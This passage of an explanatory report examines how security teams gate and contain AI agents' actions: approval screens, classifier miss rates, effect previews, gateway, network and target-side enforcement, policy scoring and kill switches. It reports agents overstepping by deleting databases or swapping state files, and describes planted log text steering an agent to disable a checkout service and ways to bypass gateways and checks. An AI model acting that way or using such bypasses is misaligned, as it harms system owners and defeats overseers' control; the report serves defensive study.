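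The rest of the difference from Anthropic's figures is mainly due to the tasks. Anthropic's 17% comes from real sessions in which an agent overstepped, and its August experiment used clearly dangerous commands. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so that a forbidden command differed from a permitted one only in the target's name. They stress that their figure isn't comparable with the 17% and doesn't contradict it. They also tested a single model on simulated systems, before Anthropic's later improvements.

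The ambiguous test is probably more informative for security operations, because an agent that isolates the wrong laptop sends an ordinary command. The classifier missed 94% of unsafe actions when the instruction named a single target and 78% when it covered a wide range, although the mix of tasks accounts for part of that gap. A rule that checks the target against a list of machines in the incident, like the context layer in Microsoft's network system, would catch a wrong name more reliably.

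When the instructions involved production or shared systems, auto mode became stricter but not much more accurate. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but its false-block rate rose from 9% to 35%. At those rates, it would block about a third of legitimate changes to important systems in a SOC and still allow most of the bad ones.

### What the approver sees

People do much better than 13.6% in some other studies. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about an office agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In one example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted note leads the agent to copy the individual invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename is ordinary, so the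 request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
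| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better information more than halved unsafe approvals. Most of the gain came from showing the facts at all. It is less certain that the combined statement improved on the log, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has an uncertainty range that includes zero. The statement also didn't help when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen.

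A SOC could have the approval gate display "this will isolate 14 machines, including a domain controller that an agent added to the group at 2:10 p.m." instead of "isolate group: infected". The gate must build that statement from its own records, not from the agent's summary.

The volunteers probably also did better because unsafe requests were so common. Someone who finds a problem in every second request keeps looking, while Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit may become the main risk when violations are rare. The two studies also involved different types of danger, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from frequency.

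Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a similar rate among 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated personal assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. But the seven actions were mild, such as adding $12 travel insurance or calling the airport, and some participants may have been happy to allow them.

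Another group in the same study saw only the actions that an AI model referred to them. The model referred all seven of the excessive actions, but people still approved 46% of them. If a SOC uses a classifier to refer doubtful requests to an analyst, the analyst may likewise approve requests that the classifier correctly flagged. Claude Code's auto mode avoids some of these approvals by sending the objection back to the agent, which has to try another approach before anyone asks a person to overrule the block.

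A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They did worst, blocking about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Pre-authorized containment depends on rules of this kind, so a security team that writes "ask" beside every difficult action still has to decide on each one when it comes up.

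### Running the command before approving it

A command's wording may not show its effects, as with Grigorev's "destroy" command. For example, "make clean" runs whatever steps a project's build file lists under "clean", so it can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, present a system called Caper that bases approval on a command's observed effects:

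1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace, which is a sealed container without network access.
2. It runs the command there and records which files the command reads or changes and which network connections it attempts.
3. A separate AI model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

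Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool also deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any approval step, 72% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 8% with Caper. Caper wrongly blocked only one of the 102 safe versions. On a broader set of 682 tasks from another research group, it reduced the share ending in harm from 20% without approval to 7%.

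With Claude Code's auto mode, harm occurred in 63% of the tasks with hidden effects. The test used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so it didn't measure the product as Anthropic sells it. When the researchers kept the same models and replaced only the built-in check with Caper, harm fell to 7%, so the improvement came from seeing the effects rather than from a better model.

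Using real effects also mattered. When a model instead predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm was just as low, but the approver blocked 62% of the safe twins because uncertain predictions led it to refuse almost everything that might be dangerous. This is a reason for security teams to have the target system calculate a preview rather than rely on the agent's prediction.

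Caper's method doesn't transfer easily to most security actions. It can undo only changes inside the container, whereas disabling an account or editing a firewall rule changes a live system outside it. The PocketOS deletion was a request to an outside service, so Caper would have detected an attempted connection but not the missing database. A SOC would need a test copy of its user directory or firewall, or a dry-run mode in the product itself. Wu and colleagues also didn't test attackers who adapt, for example with code that does harm only after leaving the test environment.

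### What 1,000 requests would look like

The table applies the rates from these studies to a hypothetical 1,000 agent requests, five of which are dangerous. The studies used different people, tasks and definitions of danger, so the rows illustrate the trade-offs but can't be used to rank the reviewers.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests caught, of 5 | Safe requests blocked, of 995 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
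| People answering frequent prompts | 0.7 | About 30 at most | Anthropic: experiment for catches, 3% rejection in everyday use for blocks |
| Classifier, clearly dangerous commands | 4.4 | 4 | Anthropic: August experiment for catches, March test for blocks |
| Classifier, real overeager actions | 4.2 | 4 | Anthropic: March tests |
| Classifier, ambiguous instructions | 1.0 | 197 | Ji and colleagues |
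| People shown a short description | 2.3 | 83 | Hossain and colleagues |
| People shown the combined effect | 3.8 | 141 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Caper, effects hidden in a tool | 4.2 | 10 | Wu and colleagues |

Even in the classifier's best case, about half of its blocks are mistakes, because safe requests are far more common than dangerous ones. If the five dangerous requests were spread over 10,000 requests, false blocks would outnumber correct ones by about nine to one. An analyst who sees mostly false alarms may start overruling every block.

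People's time is also limited. At 33 seconds per decision, reviewing 1,000 requests with the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues would take more than nine hours. Using it for only the 20 or 30 most serious requests would be practical.

### Change approval in human teams

The debate over approval predates agents. Many companies send important software changes to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team making them. DORA, a research program on software delivery, has studied whether this review helps. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes the main finding from the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which used survey data from 2014 to 2017. Teams that needed outside approval delivered changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures, but their changes failed about as often as other teams' did.

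DORA's *streamlining change approval* suggests that heavy approval could even raise the risk, because it slows delivery and leads teams to release changes in larger batches, which can do more damage. DORA instead recommends peer review during development, along with automated tests and monitoring. After the Kiro disruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, which is closer to DORA's recommendation than to approval by a board.

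Boards also rarely reject changes. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) describes a review of about a million production changes by the UK's financial regulator. Boards approved more than 90% of major changes, and some firms' boards rejected none during 2019. Like the 97% approval rate for Claude Code prompts, these figures could mean that the reviewers were inattentive or that the proposals were good.

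The DORA findings are correlations from surveys, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up approval boards. The findings also concern planned releases, not emergency containment. Still, they weaken the assumption that adding an approver further from the work makes a change safer. For a security agent, the analyst investigating the incident is probably a better approver than a manager who sees only a summary.

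### Testing a SOC's own approvers

SOC analysts may behave differently from the people in these studies. They judge suspicious activity for a living, which should help them spot a request that doesn't fit the evidence. But they also work through long queues of alerts, many of them false, which could encourage the same habit of clicking through that Anthropic saw in its testers.

A SOC can measure how often its analysts catch dangerous requests by copying the design of Anthropic's experiment. The team occasionally puts a wrong request into the real approval queue, such as isolating a domain controller because of an alert about a laptop, and ensures that approving it has no effect. Some drills should come late in a shift, and some should contain correct requests that look unusual, to measure how often analysts refuse changes they should allow. Twenty drills would be enough to distinguish a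 14% catch rate from an 89% one, but not 80% from 90%.

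## Where should the rules be enforced: in the platform, at a gateway, on the network or at the target?

The agent's platform, a gateway, the network and the target system each have different information about an action, and the rules enforced at each can be bypassed in different ways.

An April 2026 VentureBeat article by Louis Columbus, which OODA Loop summarized, contrasted Ivanti, which had built policy, approvals and data checks into its platform, with Cisco, which was adding inspection of agents' traffic at the network layer. The companies' own documents show that Ivanti's agent has much less power than the comparison suggests, and that Cisco enforces rules in several places besides the network.

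### Ivanti's rules inside the platform

According to Ivanti's *AI Agent for ITSM Self-Service*, the company's self-service agent chats with employees, searches approved help articles, drafts incident records and recommends request forms. It can create incidents only from templates that an administrator has chosen, and it asks the employee to check the draft before submission. Ivanti says the agent "does not claim autonomous endpoint, application or infrastructure remediation". On that description, it can't isolate a laptop or edit a firewall rule.

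Ivanti's other documents go further. In its April announcement, Ivanti (2026) promised "autonomous resolution" of IT requests. Two manual pages, Ivanti's *Agentic AI* and Ivanti's *Service request agent*, describe an agent that submits service requests itself instead of only recommending the form. A submitted request can start a workflow that changes something, so if an employee talks the agent into requesting administrator rights, the approval step in that workflow may be the only remaining barrier. Ivanti's *ITSM revolutionized by Agentic AI* lists workflow approvals among the safeguards.

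The best argument for enforcing rules in the platform is that the platform has the most information about why an agent is acting. It has the conversation or alert that started the task, the evidence so far and often the organization's records. Ivanti argues that AI depends on a system of record, which tracks what equipment exists. In a SOC, a platform with such records could find that the laptop an agent is about to isolate belongs to a surgeon on duty, while a network device might have only the laptop's address. The platform can also refuse an action before any request leaves it.

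However, these controls apply only within their own platform. Mouzouni gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot Studio, whose controls can't govern an agent built with LangGraph, an open-source toolkit. A company with agents from five vendors would have to write the same rule in five places and check that it has the same effect in each. The checks also run inside the platform, so an attacker who takes over the software running the agent may take over the checks too.

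### Cisco's controls for other companies' agents

Cisco sells controls for agents that it didn't build. Its *Zero Trust for Agentic AI* (2026) covers agents that customers develop, agents hosted on platforms such as Amazon's, and general assistants such as ChatGPT. "Zero trust" means checking every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. Agents may run anywhere, but they all have to reach the customer's tools and data, so Cisco considers that point of access the natural place to enforce rules.

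In *Firewalling the AI Era*, a post for Cisco, Chuvakin (2026) makes the strongest argument for enforcing rules on the network, which is that it provides independent evidence. An agent writes its own logs, so if a hijacked agent reports that it contacted one server, the firewall's separate records may show connections to six. This argument is slightly overstated for agents whose logs come from the surrounding software rather than the model, though a second record still helps if an attacker has tampered with that software.

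Chuvakin also describes the limits of this evidence. Two connections between the same systems can use the same addresses and port even though one reads a code repository and the other rewrites it. A firewall can't always identify the task from encrypted traffic, or observe actions that never cross the network. Cisco's *Securing the Agentic Frontier* (2026) also acknowledges that firewall controls don't always reflect an agent's identity or intent.

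Cisco adds more context and enforcement points. Help Net Security's *Cisco enhances security for enterprise AI adoption* (2026) reports that the February launch included checks on agents' interactions for signs of manipulation, such as a tampered tool. In March, Cisco added a gateway for all tool traffic. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco builds security framework for safe enterprise adoption of AI agents* (2026), each agent has a named human owner and gets short-lived permissions for specific tasks.

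Cisco's *Extending Zero Trust Across the Agentic AI Workflow* describes a broader product, Agent Gateway. It could let an agent fetch a file from a code repository but stop it from creating one there. Credentials stay in Cisco's vault, and the gateway adds the right one to each approved request. Much of the description is in the future tense, and Cisco warns that some features may still be in development, so customers need to check which are available.

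Cisco's DefenseClaw software can also block a tool inside the agent's sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agent runs. Cisco claims that a block takes effect in two seconds without a restart (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Cisco relies largely on review and simulation in its management platform to control its own firewall agents, though heise online's *Cisco upgrades security portfolio for autonomous AI agents* reports that they can also resolve selected issues automatically. The contrast in VentureBeat is therefore mainly between two kinds of product. Both companies enforce rules for their own agents in their own platforms, but Cisco also sells ways to control agents from elsewhere.

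### What each enforcement point can check

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for finding and calling tools. An MCP server is the software that offers the tools, such as a connector to a firewall. *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it*, by Gerstenhaber and Johnson, describes three stages of a tool call. The call starts as a choice of tool and inputs inside the agent's software, travels over the network as a web request, and becomes an operation at the server that reads data or changes something.

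The table separates that server from the target because an attacker with the firewall's password may be able to avoid the connector.

| Enforcement point | What it can check | What it can block | What escapes it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's platform | The stated task, the evidence, the tool and its inputs | Actions before they leave the platform, including local ones | Agents on other platforms; stolen credentials used elsewhere | The agent's vendor, through settings the customer can change, or the customer if it runs the platform |
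| Gateway | The agent, the tool and its inputs; the user and incident if someone supplies them | Individual tool calls, by refusing them or withholding a credential | Calls that take another route; the target's current state, unless the gateway looks it up | The customer's security team, often through a vendor's service |
| Network | Source, destination and amount of traffic; tool names and inputs after decryption | Connections to forbidden destinations; individual calls after decryption | Local actions; traffic on unmanaged routes; harmful changes inside permitted encrypted connections | The customer's network or security team |
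| Target system | The identity making the request, the exact change, the current state and sometimes the resulting state | A forbidden change, whichever route the request took | Bad changes that its rules allow; the agent's reasons for acting | The team that owns the system, within the limits of the product |

An agent's intent can't be observed directly at any of the four enforcement points. The platform comes closest because it has the user's request and the agent's explanation, but the explanation may be wrong, and planted text may have changed the agent's goal. Products that advertise "intent-aware" inspection have to infer intent from messages and behavior, so they can make the same kinds of errors as the classifiers that review coding agents.

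A gateway can apply firmer rules because it receives the tool's name and inputs in a structured form. Netskope's *MCP Gateway Overview* describes a gateway that allows or blocks traffic by server, tool or type of activity, and inspects both inputs and results. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification adds limits on how often an agent can call a tool. For example, a security team could let an agent use "isolate_machine" only on machines named in a list of employees' laptops.

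Amazon's AgentCore Policy, another gateway control, checks tool calls that pass through Amazon's AgentCore Gateway against rules kept outside the agent's code. Customers may be able to use a different vendor for the authorization decisions. Duo, Cisco's identity business, offers early access to a service that authorizes individual tool calls on Amazon's gateway and several others. As with other gateway controls, an agent that also holds a key to the target can bypass AgentCore Policy by sending requests directly to the target.

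Network products are starting to do some of a gateway's work. Microsoft's *Configure Global Secure Access MCP firewall to secure Model Context Protocol traffic* (2026) describes a firewall, still in preview, that inspects traffic between agents and remote MCP servers and allows or blocks it according to policy. Once a network product can read tool calls, whether an agent's traffic has to pass through it matters more than whether it is classed as a gateway or a network control.

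### Encrypted traffic

Most web traffic uses TLS encryption, so to read a tool call, a network device has to decrypt the traffic, then encrypt it again before sending it on. If it can't, it can detect little more than the destination and the amount of data. It may then be unable to distinguish a request to read a firewall's rules from a request to delete them, because both may go to the same address.

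Even after decryption, an MCP request can look like any other call to a web service. Gerstenhaber and Johnson explain that Cloudflare first searched for addresses containing "mcp", which missed servers with ordinary names. It now looks for a header (a labelled line at the start of the request) that gives the protocol version. The header is strong evidence of MCP, but a request without it may still be MCP, because an older client may leave it out of its first request and software that doesn't follow the standard may never send it.

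A version of MCP published on July 28, 2026 makes inspection easier. Each request now names the operation and the tool in its headers, so a network device can apply different rules to listing tools and calling one. The inputs are still in the body, so if a security agent's request had "isolate_machine" in the header, the device might still have to read the body to distinguish a laptop from a domain controller.

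Many tools don't use MCP. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion straight to Railway's API, so a gateway that handles only MCP would not have received the request. PocketOS would also have needed a network rule to stop the agent from contacting Railway directly.

Decryption also creates a security risk. Requests that contain tool inputs often include access tokens and customer data, so a device that decrypts all traffic is attractive to attackers. Some organizations exempt sensitive traffic from inspection for this reason.

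### Local actions and other routes

Some tools run on the same computer as the agent and exchange messages with it without using the network, so no firewall can inspect those messages. Grigorev's coding agent replaced one Terraform state file with another on his own computer. A network control could have examined the agent's later requests to delete systems at AWS, but not the file swap that made those requests dangerous.

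Software inside the agent's client (the program an employee uses to run the agent) can check local tools as well as remote ones. But Gerstenhaber and Johnson point out that a security team has to reproduce the check in every client its employees use. An employee can connect a new server to a coding assistant with one line of configuration, and may not tell the security team.

Employees can get around an approved gateway in two ways, which need different remedies. They may connect to a server that nobody has approved. A network control can find and block that connection, provided the traffic passes through it and is readable. Or they may connect directly to an approved server, skipping the gateway in front of it. To prevent this, the server should also refuse any request that doesn't come through the gateway.

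Cloudflare's sample network rule blocks all MCP traffic that doesn't arrive through its own gateway. This is stricter than blocking a list of known bad servers, but it works only where Cloudflare's software can detect the traffic. The rule doesn't cover a laptop on a home network without that software, though a server that rejects direct connections would still be protected.

Cloudflare uses a control called WriteGuard on its internal MCP servers, which assigns every tool a risk level. It lets reads through, adds the agent's identity and an audit record to permitted writes, and blocks critical actions before they run. Employees can't avoid it by switching clients. But it protects only the servers that implement it, and it can't stop someone from logging in to the underlying system another way.

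### Stolen credentials used against the target

An attacker may be able to reach a target directly, without going through an agent. Aviatrix, a security vendor citing Amazon, describes a campaign in which an attacker used generative AI to help compromise more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. The attacker exploited weak credentials and management interfaces exposed to the internet. The campaign did not involve hijacking security agents, but someone who steals an agent's credential could also connect directly to a target.

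Rules in the agent's platform or at a gateway would not apply to that login. A network rule could prevent strangers from reaching the firewall's management interface. The firewall itself could require a second proof of identity or refuse certain changes. OpenAI recommends enforcing authorization separately at the affected resource, even when the agent uses short-lived credentials.

Keeping the credentials at a gateway makes a hijacked agent less likely to reveal them. But it also puts them in one place, so a break-in there could give an attacker access to many systems. Checks at the targets would then limit what the attacker could do with each credential.

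### A seven-layer design for Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha combines all of these enforcement points in a design for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. It starts from the assumption that an attacker already controls the agent, and then limits what the agent can reach and change. The seven layers are:

1. **Identity:** every agent and tool server has its own identity, with short-lived tokens where it needs them.
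2. **Authorization and admission:** Kubernetes checks what the identity may do and then examines the change itself.
3. **Execution isolation:** code written by the agent runs in a sandbox without credentials.
4. **Network:** the agent can contact only listed destinations.
5. **Tool mediation:** a gateway checks each tool call and its inputs.
6. **Data and secrets:** credentials stay out of the agent's context, and tools remove sensitive data from their results.
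7. **Runtime detection:** monitoring software looks for suspicious behavior and can stop a process.

Approvals and budgets apply across the layers. The network layer begins with a "default-deny" rule, which blocks all traffic not specifically allowed. The agent can contact only the cluster's address directory, the gateway and one model service. It has no direct route to the Kubernetes API server, which receives all changes to the cluster, so it has to send requests through the gateway.

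In this design, the gateway checks the request and decides whether to pass it to a tool server, which holds the credentials for the cluster. The API server then applies its own rules before saving the change.

Podala Narasimha illustrates this with an attack on an online payment system. The attacker plants text in a log telling any agent that reads it to free up capacity by "scaling checkout to zero", which would switch off the checkout service. The design responds in stages:

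- One agent reads the log with read-only tools and gives a separate planning agent a summary, marked as quoted data. This makes it less likely that the planning agent will treat the text as an instruction.
- If the planning agent requests the change anyway, the gateway refuses it. The gateway has to check the inputs, because changing the number of copies from three to four would be harmless.
- If someone has misconfigured the gateway, the API server refuses the change.

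The network rule must allow the agent to contact its model, so sensitive material in the agent's context goes to the model's provider even if every other outside address is blocked. The rule also takes more work to set up on some clouds. Microsoft's and Google's Kubernetes services can limit outbound traffic by destination name, but Amazon's built-in network policy can't, so customers there need additional software.

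The paper reports no measurements, so its table matching threats to layers reflects the author's judgement. It proposes a useful experiment, switching off the upper layers to test whether a lower one can stop the harmful action alone. A SOC could try this in a test environment by using its agent's credential to send a forbidden change straight to the firewall. If the firewall accepts it, the protection depends entirely on the agent following the intended route.

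### One admission rule in words

Kubernetes applies an admission rule after it has identified the sender and checked its permissions, but before the change is final. The rule can make distinctions that an ordinary role can't. For example, a role can allow an agent to change how many copies of a program run, but it can't allow three copies while forbidding zero.

The sample rule in the paper covers two common types of Kubernetes workload, which are records of what programs should run. In words, it amounts to this:

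*If an agent tries to create, change or delete a workload, refuse the request if it deletes the workload, reduces it to zero copies, or affects an area reserved for Kubernetes or the agents themselves.*

If Kubernetes can't evaluate the rule because of an error, it refuses the request. The rule still applies if an attacker steals an agent's token and bypasses the gateway, because the API server receives the agent's identity with the request.

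But the rule works only if it matches that identity, and the sample code matches only identities in the agents' own area of the cluster. On the normal route, a tool server makes the change under a different identity, so the sample rule wouldn't apply. Elsewhere, Podala Narasimha says the rules should match tool identities too. A team that copied only the sample code would check changes that bypass the gateway but not those that take the normal route. Neither version would stop someone using an administrator's stolen token.

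The rule also permits harmful changes it doesn't cover. An agent could reduce a busy service from ten copies to one and overload it. Requiring at least three copies would prevent that, but might also stop an engineer's agent from shrinking a service that nobody uses.

Kubernetes lets customers write their own rules. With a firewall or user directory, they may have only the roles and checks that the vendor provides. Where the rules can be enforced therefore depends partly on which products the customer bought before deploying the agent.

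### A firewall change at all four points

Consider an invented case in which someone at the address 203.0.113.45 is guessing passwords on a company's customer portal. The agent investigating the alert has permission to edit the firewall. Its proposed change could take three forms:

- **A correct block:** stop traffic from 203.0.113.45.
- **An over-broad block:** stop traffic from 203.0.113.0/24, which covers 256 addresses, including those used by an important customer.
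- **An open rule:** allow every address on the internet to reach the portal's administration page. The agent proposes this after reading planted text in a log.

**The agent's platform** can compare the change with the alert. The correct block covers only the address in the evidence, while the over-broad block covers 256 addresses when the evidence supports blocking one. If the platform has a current list of customers' addresses, it can also identify which customers would lose access. The open rule has nothing to do with stopping password guesses, so a platform check that compares actions with the task should refuse it, though a check that relies on the agent's explanation might not.

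**The gateway** can apply fixed limits to the inputs. A team could let the agent block one address at a time, require approval for a range, and forbid any rule that allows traffic from everywhere. But these limits don't establish that a single address is malicious. Many companies send all their employees' traffic through one public address, so blocking it could cut off an entire customer. The agent could also block a range of 256 addresses through separate calls, so the gateway also needs a limit over a sequence of actions.

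**The network** can confirm that the agent is allowed to contact the firewall's management interface. Without decryption, the three requests would look much the same, so the network would pass all of them. After the change, it could show that the customer's traffic had stopped or that strangers were reaching the administration page, which would help the team find the mistake but not prevent it.

**The firewall** can compare the change with its existing rules. If the product supports it, a check here can refuse the open rule no matter who submits it. A simulation could also show that the over-broad block would stop traffic the company currently accepts. But the rules alone can't establish whether the customer's traffic is legitimate.

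Checks at the firewall can also catch a correct block that has no effect. Many firewalls read their rules from top to bottom and apply the first match. If the agent puts the new block below a rule that admits everyone to the portal, the attacker will still get through. The platform and gateway might record a successful containment, while the target's resulting state shows that nothing has changed.

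For this agent, the platform is the best place to judge whether the evidence supports blocking the address. A limit on the size of the range belongs at the gateway, where it can cover agents from several vendors. The ban on opening the administration page to everyone belongs at the firewall, so that nobody can avoid it by using a different tool.

### Engineering questions and trust in a vendor

A team can test several of the points on which vendors disagree. It can send a few of its agents' tool calls through a network product to see whether the product can read them, run a local tool to see whether any central log records the action, and try to reach the target without going through the gateway. The results will differ between companies because their tools and networks differ, so neither Ivanti's approach nor Cisco's can be right everywhere.

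Cisco argues for buying the controls from one vendor partly on the grounds that separate products for identity, access and network control leave gaps when they don't share context. A customer can test this, for example, by disabling an agent's identity and measuring how long the gateway and firewall continue to accept its requests.

If the agent, gateway and firewall all come from Cisco, the firewall log is independent of the agent but not of Cisco, so the customer has to decide how far to trust Cisco. A mistake in a shared identity service could affect every check at once. Using several vendors reduces dependence on one vendor, but gives the customer's staff more connections to configure and maintain.

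Enforcement products can also have security flaws. SANS Institute reports that attackers were exploiting a hard-coded credential in Cisco's firewall management software, which gave them access to data available to a low-privileged user. The report doesn't establish that they could change firewall rules, but it shows why a management system that approves an agent's changes shouldn't be the only safeguard.

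Customers depend more on a vendor that also runs the agent. OpenAI says the operator of a hosted platform usually takes more responsibility for securing the service and has to protect any credentials it stores. The customer still decides which systems the agent may reach and which actions need approval. The customer can test those settings from the outside but may be unable to inspect the software that enforces them.

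Customers who accept advice from a vendor's agent may not trust it with write access. TechTarget's *Cisco agentic AI security push faces enterprise trust gap* quotes an engineer at Washington Trust Bank who called Cisco's troubleshooting assistant "scary good", but that assistant diagnosed network problems and recommended steps for a person to take. If the bank later let such an agent change its firewall, the bank could keep some control by writing its own rules at the target, though it would still have to trust the firewall's maker to enforce them.

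## How is a wrong but permitted change contained and undone?

Access controls usually check one action at a time, so a series of permitted actions can still do harm, as the SANS student's test of Defender showed. Some mistakes will get past every check, so a team also needs ways to contain and reverse them.

### Judging an action by the actions before it

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that take an agent's earlier steps into account. Reading a customer database is harmless by itself, and so is sending an email, but an agent that does one after the other may be leaking data. A role that permits both actions can't tell the difference. Each rule in the proposal, called a policy, has four inputs and one output:

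policy(agent, steps so far, proposed action, shared record) → score from 0 to 1

- **Agent:** its registered identity, including its purpose, owner and risk level
- **Steps so far:** what it has done in this task, with the inputs and results
- **Proposed action:** the type of action and its inputs, such as the account to disable
- **Shared record:** relevant facts about what other agents have done

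The score is the probability that the action would break the rule. The same inputs must always produce the same score, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision. An ordinary role is a special case in which the score depends only on the agent and the type of action, and is always 0 or 1.

A "policy engine" outside the agent intercepts each action before it runs and combines the scores:

combined score = 1 − (1 − first score) × (1 − second score) × …

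Depending on the result, the engine lets the action run, pauses it for a person, or blocks it and ends the task.

Suppose a company has four administrator accounts, and an agent investigating stolen passwords may disable any of them. One policy scores each action by the share of administrator accounts that would be disabled after it. Another adds 0.02 to the score for each step the agent has taken. The company pauses actions that score 0.5 or more and blocks those that score 0.8 or more.

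| Proposed action | Administrator policy | Step policy | Combined score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a first account, after 5 steps | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.33 | Runs |
| Disable a second, after 10 steps | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Waits for an analyst |
| Disable a third, after 15 steps | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.83 | Blocked |

The agent's role would have allowed all three requests. If another agent had already disabled one account, the shared record would raise the first request's score to 0.55, and that request would wait too.

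These checks should take little computing time, because the engine can keep running totals instead of rereading the whole history. The bigger drawback is that every action depends on the engine. If it fails, the organization must either stop its agents or let them act unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues favor stopping them. In a SOC, that could halt containment in the middle of an attack, so analysts would need a manual way to respond.

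The scores are also less exact than they look. In both the example and the working version that Kaptein and colleagues describe, they are judgements of seriousness, not measured probabilities. The working version is from Kyvvu, a company with which two of the researchers are affiliated. The formula assumes that the policies are independent, and each added policy can raise the total. Ten policies that each score 0.1 combine to 0.65, enough to pause an action that no single policy scores as risky. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend running new policies in a mode that only records what they would have done.

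An agent can also get around the engine, for example by running a script that disables 50 accounts, which the engine may count as one step. Kyvvu's shared record updates with a slight delay, so two agents acting at the same moment could both pass. The policies can catch only the kinds of harmful sequences that somebody thought to write a policy for, and the paper contains no experiments showing how many they would catch in practice.

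### Limiting how many systems a mistake reaches

A cap on how many systems an agent can change at once limits the damage even from a mistake nobody anticipated. Suppose an agent writes a bad rule for the firewall software on 2,000 laptops, and the rule blocks the company's login service. Sending the rule to every laptop at once would cut off 2,000 people. But if the agent may change only ten laptops at a time, and software checks after five minutes that all ten can still log in, the check fails and the rule goes no further than those ten.

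That limit depends on the health check. If the check has a fixed chance of catching the fault after each batch, the expected number of affected laptops is 10 divided by that chance:

| Chance of catching the fault after each batch | Expected number of laptops affected |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 10% | About 100 |

Delayed faults also spread further. If the rule causes trouble only when a login session expires after 30 minutes, the agent will have changed six batches, or 60 laptops, before the first laptop fails. A small batch can miss rare faults. If the rule breaks only one laptop model, which makes up 1% of the laptops, a random batch of ten has about a 10% chance of including that model. A team can avoid this by putting at least one laptop of each model in the first batch.

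Running 200 small batches at five minutes each takes almost 17 hours. Doubling the batch size after each successful check would finish the job in eight batches and 40 minutes, but the last batch would contain 730 laptops. A routine rule can usually wait 17 hours, but an analyst needs a way to raise the cap when the change blocks malware that is spreading between laptops.

A cap on how many devices a change can reach doesn't help when one device serves everyone, such as the firewall between an office and the internet. A team could first set a new firewall rule to log the traffic it would block, and start blocking only after someone has checked the log. A bad rule may also cut laptops off from the service that would send the correction, so each laptop should remove the rule by itself if it loses contact with that service.

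The risk of a change also depends on when it happens. In *AI in SRE* (site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running), Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe agents that repair Google's own services, where taking a group of servers out of use may be safe on a normal day but dangerous when regional traffic peaks. A separate control service tests each change with a dry run and checks that it relates to an open incident and doesn't clash with another change in progress. If the risk is unusually high, the service sends the request to an engineer, even if the agent could normally act alone.

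### Stopping an agent that repeats a mistake

A circuit breaker halts an agent that keeps failing. In Podala Narasimha's design, it trips after several failed repairs of the same system, after repeated refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the problem that prompted it. Without one, an agent might keep restarting a service when the fault is in a database the service depends on, making the outage worse each time. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm because they don't require an attacker.

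In a SOC, an attacker might deliberately trip the circuit breaker by planting text that leads an agent to make several forbidden requests, so that the agent is halted just before the real attack. The breaker should therefore alert an analyst immediately and leave fixed playbooks running.

People also need a way to stop the agents themselves. Google has a "Red Button" that lets engineers pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones or withdraw agents' permission to act without approval. Podala Narasimha's version for a single agent revokes the agent's identity, shuts it down, cuts it off from the network and ends its gateway sessions. Teams need to rehearse using these controls. They also need a plan for the changes an agent has already made, which remain after it stops.

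### Google's Zero Touch Prod

Google developed many of these limits for human engineers. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) gives the example of an engineer who wants to shut down a service in a cluster with no users, but mistypes the cluster's name and shuts it down in a live cluster. Under Zero Touch Prod, every change to production must come from automation, pass a software check first, or go through an audited emergency procedure. Engineers send risky commands to a proxy, which can require a colleague's approval and make restarts gradual.

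Czapiński and Wolafka show why this matters more as an organization grows. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, the chance of at least one is about 1.4% for a team of 14 but more than 75% for 1,400 engineers. The same arithmetic applies to a company with many agents. Their outages may also be larger than this arithmetic suggests, because agents that run on the same model could all make the same mistake at once.

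In a book chapter on these proxies, Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. Czapiński and Wolafka say the company examined a sample of its outage reports and extrapolated to the rest. Their slides refer to 13% of "all outages in scope", so it isn't clear whether the figure covers every outage or only certain types. The figure is Google's judgement of what would have happened, not a measured fall in outages, and it comes from a period when people and conventional software made the changes.

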